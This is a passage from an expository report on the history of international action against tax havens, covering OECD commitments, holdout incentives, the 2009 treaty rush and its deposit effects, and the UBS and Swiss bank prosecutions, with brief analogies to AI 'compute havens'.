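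Lukas Hakelberg, in *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (2020), puts more weight on power. He argues that international tax rules depend largely on what the American government wants, because no other government controls access to such large markets, and that domestic politics determines what the American government wants. Later events support his view. After 2008, havens could make much the same arguments, but they gave way once Washington threatened their banks. Sharman could answer that in 2001 the arguments worked on Washington itself. O'Neill testified that he had found it "pretty compelling" to hear finance ministers from tiny countries complain of unfair treatment. But he was Treasury Secretary in an administration that was cutting taxes at home, so he needed little persuading.

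Countries found it easier to agree on the narrower aim than to achieve it. Thirty OECD members and 33 committed havens would have needed 990 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, and in 2007 Sullivan counted about 15. Even a country that had agreed to share information might not provide it. Cohen told the senators that while he ran the IRS, one country promised to share information in criminal cases. He sent it a request about the worst case his staff could find and had received nothing after a year and a half.

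Still, the campaign against secrecy survived the retreat. A Republican Treasury had publicly endorsed the short list of demands that remained, and the G20 took them up in 2009. Easson's complaint is harder to answer, because the OECD had dropped its main demand on havens about paper profits and did not begin another major effort against profit shifting until 2013.

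## Why havens made their commitments conditional on others

By April 2002, 25 of the 35 listed havens had promised the OECD that they would share information. According to *Commitments, Sanctions, International Dialogue* (2002), a briefing from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, which promotes the country's financial industry, most would reform only if their competitors, including rich countries, had to meet the same standard. Officials called this a "level playing field".

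Havens had a real commercial reason to make their promises conditional, because one that reformed alone would lose customers to the rest. But a haven could always find some competitor that had not reformed, so it is understandable that Sharman considered the promises nearly worthless.

### The commitments of 2000 to 2002

In July 2000 the Isle of Man joined the Channel Islands in refusing to reform unless countries with similar tax systems had to do the same. They complained that the OECD had left Switzerland and Luxembourg off its list, according to Accountancy Age's *Isle of Man commits to OECD reforms*. The Isle of Man gave in that December. The OECD announced the island's commitment without mentioning any condition, but invited it to the next meeting of the OECD's Global Forum, where governments would discuss how to design the information agreements.

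Jersey and Guernsey held out longer and seem to have got better terms. They announced their commitments on 27 February 2002, a day before the extended deadline. According to Mondaq (2002), a website that publishes articles by law firms and other advisers, in identical letters they assumed that other jurisdictions, including OECD members, would face the OECD's defensive measures if they did not make equivalent commitments. Jersey also made signing an information agreement conditional on "full reciprocity", meaning that the other country had to have equivalent rules for exchanging the same information.

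The Bahamas followed in March after months of negotiation. In *Statement On The Agreement Of A Commitment*, its finance minister, Sir William Allen (2002), said its commitment depended on a level playing field with every jurisdiction with which "The Bahamas is materially in competition" in cross-border financial services. Read literally, that condition covers Hong Kong and Singapore, which the OECD had never listed.

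The Cook Islands may have gone further still. TrustNet, a trust company there, wrote in *Cook Islands To Be Removed from OECD List Of "Tax Havens"* (2002) that the government had "effectively reserved the right to withdraw" if the playing field was not level. TrustNet sold offshore trusts and had reason to reassure its customers, so this is weak evidence of the commitment letter's legal effect, though better evidence of what customers were being told.

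The OECD could hardly reject the condition in principle. O'Neill supported it, and Gabriel Makhlouf, who chaired the OECD's tax committee, agreed that financial services are "extremely mobile" and that it was in nobody's interest for harmful business to move to places with lower standards. But Switzerland and Luxembourg extended their abstentions to the 2001 progress report, as New Zealand's Inland Revenue (2001) noted. The havens were waiting for Luxembourg, which, according to the trade magazine Global Custodian, would not cooperate until Switzerland did.

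### The Global Forum takes up the demand

In October 2003 the Global Forum, which now has more than 170 members, was still a series of meetings between OECD members and havens that had made commitments. Forty governments attended that month's meeting in Ottawa, which Terepai Maoate, deputy prime minister of the Cook Islands, chaired with Makhlouf. In their closing statement, printed in BFSB's *OECD’s Global Forum on Taxation* (2003), the participants recognised that a global level playing field "does not yet exist". They also agreed to look for ways to involve important financial centres that were staying away.

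The timing suited the havens. In June, EU governments had allowed three OECD members, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg, to withhold tax on foreigners' interest instead of reporting it, which let them keep bank customers' names secret.

The Forum met again in Berlin in June 2004 and endorsed the aim of high standards that permit "fair competition between all countries, large and small", in the words of BFSB's *Global Level Playing Field* (2004). The G20 added that year that financial centres that chose not to meet the standards should not benefit from that choice, but neither body had a way to enforce this.

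When 55 governments met in Melbourne in November 2005, the Forum had a review of the relevant laws in 81 countries to discuss. BFSB's *Global Forum Reports on Progress and Next Steps* (2005) names the 18 members of the group that worked on the level playing field. Ten were havens that the OECD had either listed in 2000 or left off that year's list in return for advance commitments. Neither Switzerland nor Luxembourg belonged to the group. The Forum also asked governments that still used the 2000 list in their own laws to take account of what the havens had done since.

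The OECD published the review as *Tax Co-operation 2006* (2006), explaining that business should not "simply migrate" from countries that exchange information to countries that don't. The havens had made the same argument in 2000. They had previously had no say over the criteria, but now they held a majority in the group that worked on applying the standard fairly. However, the review compared laws, so it couldn't show whether a country answered requests for information in practice.

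The havens also complained that the terms for exchanging information were unfair. Large countries usually exchange information under double taxation treaties, which also lower taxes on investment between the two countries. Small havens were mostly offered a tax information exchange agreement (TIEA), a bilateral treaty that provides only for exchange on request.

### Why the last haven gains most

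A hypothetical example shows why the havens worried. Ten havens each hold $100 billion of foreign deposits and earn 1% on them, or $1 billion a year. Nine agree to share information, and 60% of their deposits, or $540 billion, moves to the tenth. The tenth then holds $640 billion and earns $6.4 billion a year.

If ten havens each earned $1 billion a year and nine complied, with 60% of the nine's business moving to the tenth, the tenth would gain $5.4 billion a year. If the tenth complied too, the money would have no secret haven to move to, and the tenth would earn at most its original $1 billion. A penalty would therefore have to cost the tenth more than $5.4 billion a year to make complying worthwhile. The 60% is a guess, but economists later found that some deposits moved to less cooperative havens after 2009.

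Most of the gain from holding out comes when few holdouts remain. If the money spreads evenly among the havens that have not complied, each of them earns $1.6 billion after five have complied, $3.4 billion after eight and $6.4 billion after nine. Each haven that has complied earns only $400 million. No haven therefore wants to comply early, and each one that does makes holding out more profitable for the rest.

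A haven can protect itself by promising to reform only when all the others do, but a single holdout then excuses every haven that made this promise.

### Elsayyad and Konrad's case for one joint agreement

Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) built a formal model of this problem in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* and concluded that governments should deal with all the havens at once. In the model, one high-tax country faces two havens that compete for its residents' money. To keep the analysis clear, they assumed that the country pays havens to close instead of threatening them.

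Suppose the residents have $500 billion. These figures are invented too, but the formulas are Elsayyad and Konrad's. Of this $500 billion, $440 billion never leaves home. Another $20 billion will go only to haven A, perhaps because its owners speak the language there, and $10 billion will go only to haven B. The remaining $30 billion goes to whichever haven is cheaper. The highest tax the country can charge is 1% of capital a year, and nobody will pay a haven more than they save in tax.

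Haven A can forget about the mobile money and charge its loyal customers the full 1%, which earns it $200 million. To earn as much from the whole $50 billion it could attract, it would have to charge at least 0.4%, so it never goes lower than that. Haven B can therefore charge just under 0.4%, win the mobile money and earn about $160 million on $40 billion. (Both havens vary their fees at random in the model, so these are average earnings.)

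If A closes, B has no competitor. It charges the full 1% and earns $400 million. If B closes instead, A earns $500 million.

The country can make a joint offer that pays out only if both havens accept. Neither can then hope to become the only haven by refusing, so each will settle for what it earns while competing with the other. If the country approaches the havens one at a time, the second will want what it could earn as the only haven left.

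| Offer | Paid to A | Paid to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint offer | $200 million | $160 million | $360 million |
| A first, then B | $200 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| B first, then A | $500 million | $160 million | $660 million |

Closing both havens brings in $600 million of extra tax, of which the treasury keeps $240 million if it makes them a joint offer. Residents are $240 million worse off because they pay more in tax than they used to pay in fees, so the country gains only if a dollar of public revenue is worth more than a private dollar. Elsayyad and Konrad assume that it is, since other taxes do economic damage. If the offers are made one at a time, the havens receive at least the full $600 million. Closing only one haven is worse than closing neither, because the extra tax at best covers the payment to that haven and the remaining haven raises its fees.

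If governments must take on havens one at a time, then in the model they do better to start with the haven that has more loyal customers, as the table shows. The OECD's members had done roughly the opposite. Elsayyad and Konrad found that the recent agreements were mainly with smaller havens, and that OECD countries and financial centres had signed only 100 TIEAs between 2000 and the G20's London summit in April 2009. They also cite Robert Kudrle, who found no significant effect of the OECD's campaign on foreign portfolio investment in the Cayman Islands and other havens.

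The case for a joint agreement depends on a government being able to act for all the high-tax countries and convince havens that its offer is all or nothing. The OECD could do neither. Even a joint offer may fail if each haven expects the other to refuse, although a small payment to a haven that accepts alone would fix this.

The use of payments is the more doubtful assumption. Governments have to pay every haven that accepts, but they carry out threats only against those that refuse. They can also concentrate their threats on the tenth haven after nine have complied, so a sequence of deals might be more workable with sanctions than with payments. The last haven would still have the most to lose by giving in.

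Other models support acting together. In the model in *Tax havens compliance with international standards* (2016), identical havens with perfect information may still comply at different dates, and high-tax countries lose the least tax base when all havens comply together and as early as possible. Konrad and a co-author later found that governments negotiating over taxes are least likely to reach worldwide agreement when talks proceed one country at a time and the most unpredictable country comes last.

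### The United States outside the CRS

More than 100 jurisdictions now exchange account data automatically every year under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The United States is the large country that has stayed out, but it receives similar data anyway because FATCA makes foreign banks report their American clients.

The United States does send some information to partner countries under its reciprocal FATCA agreements. The Internal Revenue Service tells them about interest that American banks pay to individuals living there, and about dividends and some other income from American sources. It does not tell them account balances or who controls a company that owns an account.

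Suppose the surgeon from the earlier example moves the $1 million to a bank in Miami. If the account is in the surgeon's own name and the home country has a reciprocal agreement with the United States, the home tax authority learns about the $50,000 of interest. If a British Virgin Islands shell company owns the account, the tax authority learns nothing about the surgeon. Under the CRS, the bank would have to find out who controls the shell company and report that person.

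The United States replies that it already exchanges data automatically and that FATCA came first. In the reciprocal agreements, it accepts that it ought to reach an equivalent level of exchange and promises to support the necessary legislation. The Obama administration asked Congress for a law to collect account balances, but Congress did not pass one. Bankers in Florida and Texas sued unsuccessfully to stop the reporting of interest, arguing that foreign depositors would take their money elsewhere. The Bahamas had made much the same argument in 2002. In March 2025 the Treasury also stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the government.

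The playing field is still not level by the havens' own test, yet Switzerland, Jersey, the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands all joined the CRS. Either the condition was partly a bargaining position, or the pressure on them eventually outweighed it. In both cases, the havens could fairly complain about a large exception, but it did not stop them from reforming. A compute haven could make the same complaint about a large AI power outside an agreement.

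### The 2026 exemption from the minimum tax

American companies have since also received separate treatment under the global minimum tax. The rules are meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15% in every country where they report profits. If a haven charges less, it can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates.

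In January 2026 governments agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the charges that countries other than the haven could impose. They call the arrangement "side-by-side" because the American tax on foreign profits operates alongside the global one. Since 2023, Republicans in Congress had pushed for higher taxes on investors from countries that imposed such charges on American companies. They dropped the plan in June 2025 after the G7 backed an exemption.

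The OECD denies that the exemption lets American companies escape a minimum tax. Its *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (2026) describes the American system as what prompted the global one, and as "robust minimum taxation" in its own right. Governments have also promised to deal with any "level playing field risks" and to complete a review in 2029.

The two systems can still give very different results. A group that earns $100 million in a haven with no tax and $100 million in a country with a 30% tax pays $30 million, or 15% of the total. An American group would generally owe nothing more, because the United States combines a company's foreign profits. A European group would owe about another $15 million, because the global rules treat each country separately.

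This partly repeats the pattern of the CRS. In both cases the United States kept its own system and other governments accepted it as close enough, though this time the United States does tax the profits in question. The exemption may do more to weaken havens' incentive to tax. Before 2026 a haven lost little by taxing a subsidiary at 15%, because some other government would otherwise have taken the money. That is no longer true for American groups, so a haven that keeps its top-up tax could lose their business to one that has none.

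## The 2009 grey list and the rush to sign information treaties

During the OECD's first campaign, havens made many promises but signed very few treaties. On 2 April 2009, G20 leaders meeting in London during a deep recession set out to get the treaties signed. They said they stood "ready to deploy sanctions to protect our public finances and financial systems" and declared that the era of banking secrecy was over.

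The sanctions were vague. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) promised "a toolbox of effective counter measures for countries to consider". These were much the same measures as those the OECD had listed in 2000, which its members had never jointly imposed. The declaration set no date for sanctions and did not require any country to impose them.

### Why the threat was credible in 2009

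According to *With which countries do tax havens share information?* (Bilicka and Fuest, 2012), the financial crisis gave governments two new reasons to act against tax havens. The recession had damaged public finances, so governments needed the revenue. Many people also thought havens had contributed to the crisis by letting financial institutions escape regulation.

Scandals added to the pressure. Bank employees had stolen client data and passed it to tax authorities. In 2008 Germany investigated 600 to 700 of its citizens over money in Liechtenstein, according to *The OECD Initiative on Tax Havens* (Jackson 2010), a report to the US Congress. The United States was also pursuing the Swiss bank UBS. The US government had changed sides since 2001, and a month after the summit President Obama announced plans to "crack down on illegal overseas tax evasion".

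The threat of a blacklist had some effect before the leaders met. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium, the OECD members that had held out against its standard on bank information, dropped their reservations in early 2009 to avoid being listed, according to the tax planners' association ITPA. This deprived other havens of their best excuse, that some OECD members also rejected the standard. The last three havens on the OECD's uncooperative list gave in that March.

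### Three groups and a threshold of 12

On the day of the summit, the OECD (2009) published a progress report that sorted jurisdictions by whether they had adopted its standard. The standard required jurisdictions to exchange information on request in all tax matters, regardless of bank secrecy.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Had "substantially implemented" the standard | 40 | United States, Britain, Jersey, Barbados |
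| Had committed to it but not substantially implemented it (the grey list) | 38 | Switzerland, Luxembourg, Singapore, Cayman Islands, Panama |
| Had not committed to it (the blacklist) | 4 | Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines, Uruguay |

Hong Kong and Macao were in none of the groups. They appeared only in a footnote to China's entry, as jurisdictions that had committed to the standard.

To move from the grey list to the top group, a jurisdiction had to sign 12 agreements that met the standard, which could be TIEAs or double taxation treaties with a suitable clause on information. The OECD's *Countering Offshore Tax Evasion* (2009), a set of answers for journalists, said there was no "hard and fast" line but called 12 a good indicator for the time being. It also said a haven with 12 treaties would still have to agree to exchange information with any other country that needed it, and that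 12 treaties with other havens would not count. Britain and France wanted the number to rise if progress stalled, according to a communiqué quoted in Tax Research UK's *12 is not enough!* (2009).

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that within five days, all 42 jurisdictions in the lower two groups had committed to signing 12 treaties. But only the four blacklisted countries were making a new promise, and their commitments emptied the blacklist. The other 38 had already committed to the standard itself. Fourteen havens had done so by 2003 and had not signed a single agreement since.

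The more important change was that a haven now needed treaties to get off the OECD's list, whereas in 2002 it had needed only a letter. It therefore had to find other governments willing to sign them.

### Whom the havens signed with

Havens signed more than 300 treaties between the summit and the end of 2009. By May 2011 the OECD (2011) had moved most of the havens on the grey list, including Andorra, the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, to the top group.

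Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. Such treaties are almost useless for catching tax evaders. The Cayman Islands, for example, does not tax income, so it has no reason to ask Bermuda what Cayman residents earn there. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that havens probably signed them only to reach the required 12 treaties without conceding much.

The one-third figure depends on which countries count as havens. Bilicka and Fuest found that only 33 of the 555 TIEAs that havens signed from 2008 to 2011 were between two havens. They left out double taxation treaties and used a shorter list of havens than Johannesen and Zucman, who also counted Austria, Belgium and Chile as havens.

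Critics also suspected havens of picking partners too small to matter. Tax Research UK's *The biggest tax avoidance scheme ever?* (2009) predicted within weeks of the summit that havens would sign with Greenland and the Faroe Islands, as Jersey and the Isle of Man already had. Greenland and the Faroe Islands each ended up with 34 TIEAs, as many as Denmark, while the United States had 13. Tax Research UK's *The world's tax havens are just laughing at regulation meant to control* (2012) listed treaties that it said nobody would ever use, such as Greenland's with Guatemala, and put them at almost 20% of the total.

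Bilicka and Fuest have a more innocent explanation for the treaties with Greenland. In 2006 the Nordic governments decided to approach havens together, so a haven that signed with Sweden usually signed with Greenland and the Faroes too. But this also helped the havens, because a single set of talks could bring them seven of the 12 treaties they needed.

On average, havens signed more treaties with countries that traded with them or invested in them heavily, but a typical haven could exchange information with only 2.4 of the five countries that invested most in it. Trade and investment figures are also imperfect proxies for hidden bank accounts, which don't show up in either.

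### What happened to the deposits

In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. Over the next few months, somebody taped one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money returned to France only after the tapes became public.

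Johannesen and Zucman tested whether other depositors had the same idea. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave them confidential figures on who held deposits in 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Their basic regression was

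$$\log(\text{Deposits}_{ijq}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Signed}_{ijq} + \gamma_{ij} + \theta_q + \epsilon_{ijq}$$

where *i* is the depositors' country, *j* the haven and *q* the quarter. *Signed* equals 1 if the two had a treaty in that quarter and 0 if they did not. The term $\gamma_{ij}$ absorbs lasting features of the pair, such as distance or a common language, and $\theta_q$ absorbs whatever affected all deposits in a quarter, such as the financial crisis. So β compares deposits before and after a treaty with deposits in pairs that had none.

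Johannesen and Zucman estimated that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11% (β = −0.116). The effect took two quarters or more to appear and was closer to 17% after a year, probably because treaties took three to five quarters to come into force. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties. If evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, an 11% fall in the total means that about 22% of the evaders' money left.

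Most of the money seems to have gone to other havens. Each treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Suppose French residents have $100 billion in havens, and a haven holding $10 billion of it signs a treaty with France. By rough estimates from one version of the regression, that haven would lose about $1.4 billion, and the others would gain about 1.2% on the remaining $90 billion, or $1.1 billion.

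Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but they rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Jersey lost the most deposits, and Hong Kong, which the OECD had mentioned only in a footnote to its list, gained the most.

Elsayyad and Konrad's model predicts this displacement when governments deal with havens one at a time, and Johannesen and Zucman cite it in support of a single agreement covering all havens. The movement was much smaller than the 60% in the earlier ten-haven example, so havens did gain by holding out, but less than in that example.

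### How far to trust the estimates

Johannesen and Zucman found that earlier growth in deposits did not predict who would sign, which suggests that havens did not sign mostly with countries whose deposits were already shrinking. Treaties also had no effect on deposits that banks held with one another, which have nothing to do with personal evasion. The evidence for relocation is weaker than the evidence for the 11% fall. When they allowed for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven, they still found the fall but could no longer detect the relocation.

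Shell companies are a bigger problem. If a French resident owns a Swiss account through a company in Panama, the statistics record the deposit as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens, about $550 billion, belonged on paper to residents of other havens. A shell company doesn't protect its owner from a treaty, because a bank has to know who the owner is and disclose it on request, so these depositors had as much reason to move their money as anyone else.

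Johannesen and Zucman found that the 11% figure may greatly understate how strongly evaders reacted. They estimate that a treaty between France and Switzerland could cut the Swiss deposits that French residents hold through shells by 45%. But that assumes French residents own a tenth of all Swiss deposits held through shells, and nobody knows the true share.

The study also covers only deposits, although stocks and bonds made up about three-quarters of the wealth that foreigners kept in Switzerland. Some evaders may have started to declare their accounts without moving them, but there is little sign of this in the Swiss figures. The share of interest that EU residents declared to their own tax authorities rose, but it remained around 10 to 20% and rose no faster in the 15 countries that signed a treaty with Switzerland than in the 12 that did not.

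### Why exchange on request catches few evaders

A tax authority needs to know a good deal before it can use a treaty. The standard prohibits "fishing expeditions", so the authority cannot ask the haven for a list of accounts held by the home country's residents. It will request information about the surgeon with the hidden account only if it already suspects the surgeon. It normally has to name the surgeon, give the tax years, say why it thinks the bank has the information and show that the information is relevant to an investigation. It should also have tried every reasonable means of getting the information at home.

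The United States completed only 894 information requests to other countries between 2006 and 2010, according to *Tax Administration* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. ABC7 New York's *European banks aiding U.S. tax cheats?* reported that UBS alone estimated it had 19,000 undeclared accounts for American clients, against 1,000 declared ones. At 894 requests every five years, the Internal Revenue Service would need more than a century to ask about those undeclared accounts. The comparison is crude, because the requests went to many countries and covered companies as well as people. But new treaties did not quickly increase the number of requests. In 2010 the United States sent 165 new ones, the fewest of the five years.

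A small chance of detection can still deter people, as the OECD's supporters argued, and the fall in deposits suggests that it deterred some. But by the same estimates, most evaders left their money where it was, and they may have judged the risk correctly.

### A target that havens could count

Governments need a simple rule to run a list like this, because they cannot easily argue over 84 separate legal systems. A count of treaties is public and hard to dispute. But with this rule, each haven also knew the minimum it had to do.

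Connecting the 52 havens in Johannesen and Zucman's data to all their possible partners would have taken about 11,000 treaties. If each haven had stopped at 12, they would have signed at most 624, less than 6% of that total. Bilicka and Fuest found that havens did slow down after the twelfth treaty, but cautioned that the treaties were too recent for a firm conclusion. Evaders could move their money to any haven that had no treaty with their home country, and the havens with the fewest treaties gained deposits.

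A better threshold would have measured how much of a haven's foreign money its treaties covered. Switzerland could not then have made up for a missing treaty with Germany by signing one with the Faroes. But this would have required figures on which countries' residents owned the deposits, and Johannesen and Zucman got theirs only by promising not to publish them. The equivalent mistake with a compute haven would be to clear it after it had signed a set number of inspection agreements, because it could sign them with countries that have no AI developers.

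### The OECD's defence

The OECD wanted more than 12 signed treaties. Jeffrey Owens told Canadian members of parliament that the number had seemed "very ambitious" when the OECD chose it, but that they should see it as a minimum, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In September 2009, the OECD also restructured the Global Forum so that members would review one another's laws and then test whether the treaties worked in practice.

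The OECD's main argument was that exchange on request was a "major step forward" for places that had exchanged nothing before. More than 40 offshore centres had rejected the standard in 2000, but none still did by June 2009. In a 2010 brief to Denmark's parliament (Folketinget 2010), the OECD claimed more progress in 2009 than in the whole decade before. It later reported that rich countries had collected almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that this corresponds to about $350 billion in disclosed assets, out of roughly $6 trillion that households held in havens.

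The OECD was right that the treaties were an advance on ten years of promises. It is less clear whether governments had to begin with something as weak as exchange of information on request. Most OECD countries already sent each other some information automatically, and a multilateral convention on tax assistance was in force that could have replaced hundreds of separate negotiations. The OECD had settled for exchange on request in the early 2000s, when it had little power over the havens. The G20 enforced the same standard in 2009, although it had much more power by then.

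## The UBS prosecution, FATCA and the end of Swiss bank secrecy

While tax havens were signing treaties with Greenland, American prosecutors were getting more from Switzerland by threatening to prosecute its largest bank. Because UBS depended on the American market and the Swiss economy depended on UBS, Swiss ministers had to choose between protecting the bank and upholding their secrecy law.

### How a threat to a bank reaches its government

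Emmenegger, a political scientist at the University of St. Gallen, explains why banks fear American prosecutors. A bank can hardly do international business without trading in dollars, or with banks that do. American authorities control access to the dollar system and treat either link as enough to give them jurisdiction over the bank. If they indict it, other banks generally see that as reason enough to cut ties. Each has a motive to leave early if it expects the others to leave, so the indicted bank can run out of cash long before a trial. Prosecutors can therefore often pressure a bank just by making it known that they are considering an indictment.

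The prosecutors wanted clients' names, so UBS could not settle the case with a fine alone. Disclosing the names was a crime under the Swiss banking act of 1934, and UBS could not comply without help from its own government. Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, argues that Switzerland was badly placed to refuse because it depended on the welfare of its largest banks.

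UBS's balance sheet at the end of 2008 was more than three times Switzerland's annual output. That October the government had put 6 billion francs into the bank, and the central bank had agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its bad assets. An indictment four months later could have undone the rescue.

### Birkenfeld's evidence and the Senate inquiry

The United States had this power over banks long before using it. *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders* points out that American authorities did not enforce their conspiracy law against a foreign bank for helping tax evaders until 2008. They needed evidence from inside a bank, which Bradley Birkenfeld supplied.

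Birkenfeld, an American, worked for UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005. In 2007 he gave documents and testimony to Carl Levin's Senate subcommittee, which had questioned O'Neill in 2001. He also approached the Justice Department, but prosecutors charged him. In June 2008 he pleaded guilty to helping a property developer, Igor Olenicoff, hide $200 million and evade $7.2 million in tax. A judge later sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money their information brings in.

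The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008) describes the business he had worked in. In October 2005 UBS held about 18.5 billion francs in undeclared accounts for American clients, compared with 2.6 billion in declared ones. The undeclared accounts had earned the bank about 180 million francs so far that year, roughly eight times as much as the declared ones.

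UBS had kept these accounts secret while belonging to the Qualified Intermediary programme, an American reporting scheme. Member banks reported American clients who held American securities, and in return did not have to name their foreign clients. When UBS joined in 2001, its American clients sold over $2 billion of American securities so that UBS would not have to report them. At least 250 others moved assets to new accounts in the names of shell companies, trusts or foundations, which UBS treated as foreign even though it knew Americans owned them.

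UBS did not think its American offices made it vulnerable. In a November 2002 letter, it assured clients that possible pressure on its US units "does not change anything".

### The two UBS settlements of 2009

On 1 July 2008 a federal court in Florida let the IRS serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about people whom the tax authority cannot yet name. This avoided the main weakness of exchange on request. In November a grand jury indicted Raoul Weil, a senior UBS executive. (A jury acquitted him in 2014.)

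On 18 February 2009 UBS accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but ask the court to dismiss it if the company keeps its promises. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009), UBS paid $780 million, agreed to stop serving American clients with undeclared accounts and immediately handed over some clients' names.

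According to Birkenfeld's plea, UBS took in about $200 million a year from the undeclared accounts, so the payment equaled about four years of that revenue. UBS could afford it, but it is much less clear that the bank could have survived an indictment.

UBS could release the client names because the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered it to, using emergency powers meant for protecting banks. Fewer than 300 clients lost their secrecy before they could appeal. In January 2010 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful. The Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2011, finding that the danger to the economy had justified an exception.

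The day after the agreement, the Justice Department asked the Florida court to enforce its summons for the other names. It said the summons covered as many as 52,000 accounts. If the court had agreed, UBS would have had to defy the court or break Swiss law, and would have faced penalties either way. The two governments settled in August. Under their tax treaty, the IRS would send Switzerland a request for information on about 4,450 accounts, identified by their features instead of their owners' names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* (2009) says Switzerland would also accept similar requests about other banks if the facts followed the same pattern. The United States dropped its enforcement action but could resume it if the results fell well short.

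That agreement also conflicted with Swiss law. Switzerland treated tax fraud, such as forging documents, as a crime, but not tax evasion, such as leaving an account off a return. Its treaty with the United States covered only "tax fraud and the like". In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for a client who had only failed to declare an account, because the government could not widen a treaty on its own authority. The two governments then rewrote the agreement as a treaty amendment, which the Swiss parliament approved in June and which applied to accounts from as far back as 2001. By November the IRS had information on more than 4,000 accounts and withdrew the summons.

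### Why 14,700 Americans came forward

The IRS offered reduced penalties to people who declared their accounts before it found them. Someone whose Swiss account had peaked at $1 million would pay 20% of that, or $200,000, plus the unpaid tax, interest and a penalty of 20% of that tax. The offer no longer applied if the IRS received the person's name from Switzerland first. The penalty for wilfully failing to report the account was up to half its value for each year, so two years of penalties could take the whole $1 million.

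Clients had to decide whether to come forward without knowing if they were among the 4,450. The two governments published the selection criteria only in November 2009, after the offer had closed. By then more than 14,700 taxpayers had come forward, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department & IRS Announce Results of UBS Settlement* (2009). The offer brought in far more cases than five years of American information requests to other countries.

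Not all of these people were UBS clients, but after one bank had handed over clients' names, customers of any Swiss bank could reasonably worry that theirs would do the same.

### Wegelin and the banks that took UBS's clients

Some UBS clients moved their money instead of declaring it, and Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, set out to attract them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Bank Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court To Conspiracy* (2013), Wegelin told potential American clients that it had no offices outside Switzerland and was therefore less exposed to American pressure than UBS.

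The Swiss bank Wegelin made dollar payments through an account at a UBS branch in Connecticut. In February 2012 prosecutors indicted Wegelin and moved to confiscate the money in that account, eventually taking $16.2 million. Wegelin had sold most of its business to another Swiss bank the week before. It pleaded guilty in January 2013, closed after 271 years and paid about $74 million in total. Its undeclared American accounts held $1.2 billion at their peak, only about 5% of what it managed. Good Authority, a political science website, calls the threat to cut off access to American payment systems "existential" even for global banks, and Wegelin's closure gave other Swiss bankers reason to take that threat seriously.

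By August 2013 another 14 banks were under investigation without a settlement, according to *The U.S. Tax Program for Swiss banks*. That month the American and Swiss governments offered most of the other Swiss banks the Swiss Bank Program. A bank that had probably broken American law could avoid prosecution if it described its American business, gave details of the accounts and paid a penalty. The bank did not hand over account holders' names directly, but the details let the IRS request them under the treaty.

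The penalty depended on when the accounts were opened. It was 20% of the value of undeclared accounts that existed in August 2008, 30% for those opened over the next seven months, and 50% for those opened after February 2009, when the UBS agreement became public. A bank with $100 million in old accounts that took in another $20 million from clients leaving UBS after February 2009 would owe $30 million, a third of it for the new accounts. Banks could reduce the penalty by showing that clients had declared their accounts.

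Participating banks also had to report where departing clients had sent their money. This directly addressed the displacement that had weakened the 2009 treaties, because prosecutors could now trace clients who changed banks. The rule worked best when the money stayed in Switzerland. If it went to Singapore, prosecutors learned the name of the new bank but had to open another case.

The Swiss parliament refused in June 2013 to pass a special law letting banks cooperate with U.S. authorities, so the government issued the banks individual permits. *Justice Department Reaches Final Resolutions Under Swiss Bank Program* records agreements with 80 banks between March 2015 and January 2016 and more than $1.36 billion in penalties.

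### Credit Suisse's two guilty pleas

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, was already under investigation, so it could not join the program. In May 2014 it pleaded guilty to helping Americans file false tax returns and agreed to pay $2.6 billion, then the largest payment in a criminal tax case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Aid and Assist U.S. Taxpayers* (2014).

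Credit Suisse paid about 35 times as much as Wegelin and stayed open. Emmenegger argues that this was because American authorities had learned to warn other banks in advance and reassure them, so that nobody panicked. His *The long arm of justice* (2015) uses the Swiss conflict to dispute the common view that states have lost control of international banks. He seems to be right, at least about the United States. The Oxford Business Law Blog's *The New Financial Extraterritoriality* (2018) counts nearly $32 billion in American penalties on the largest foreign banks from 2008 to 2016, though this total includes penalties for money laundering, sanctions violations and other offences as well as tax.

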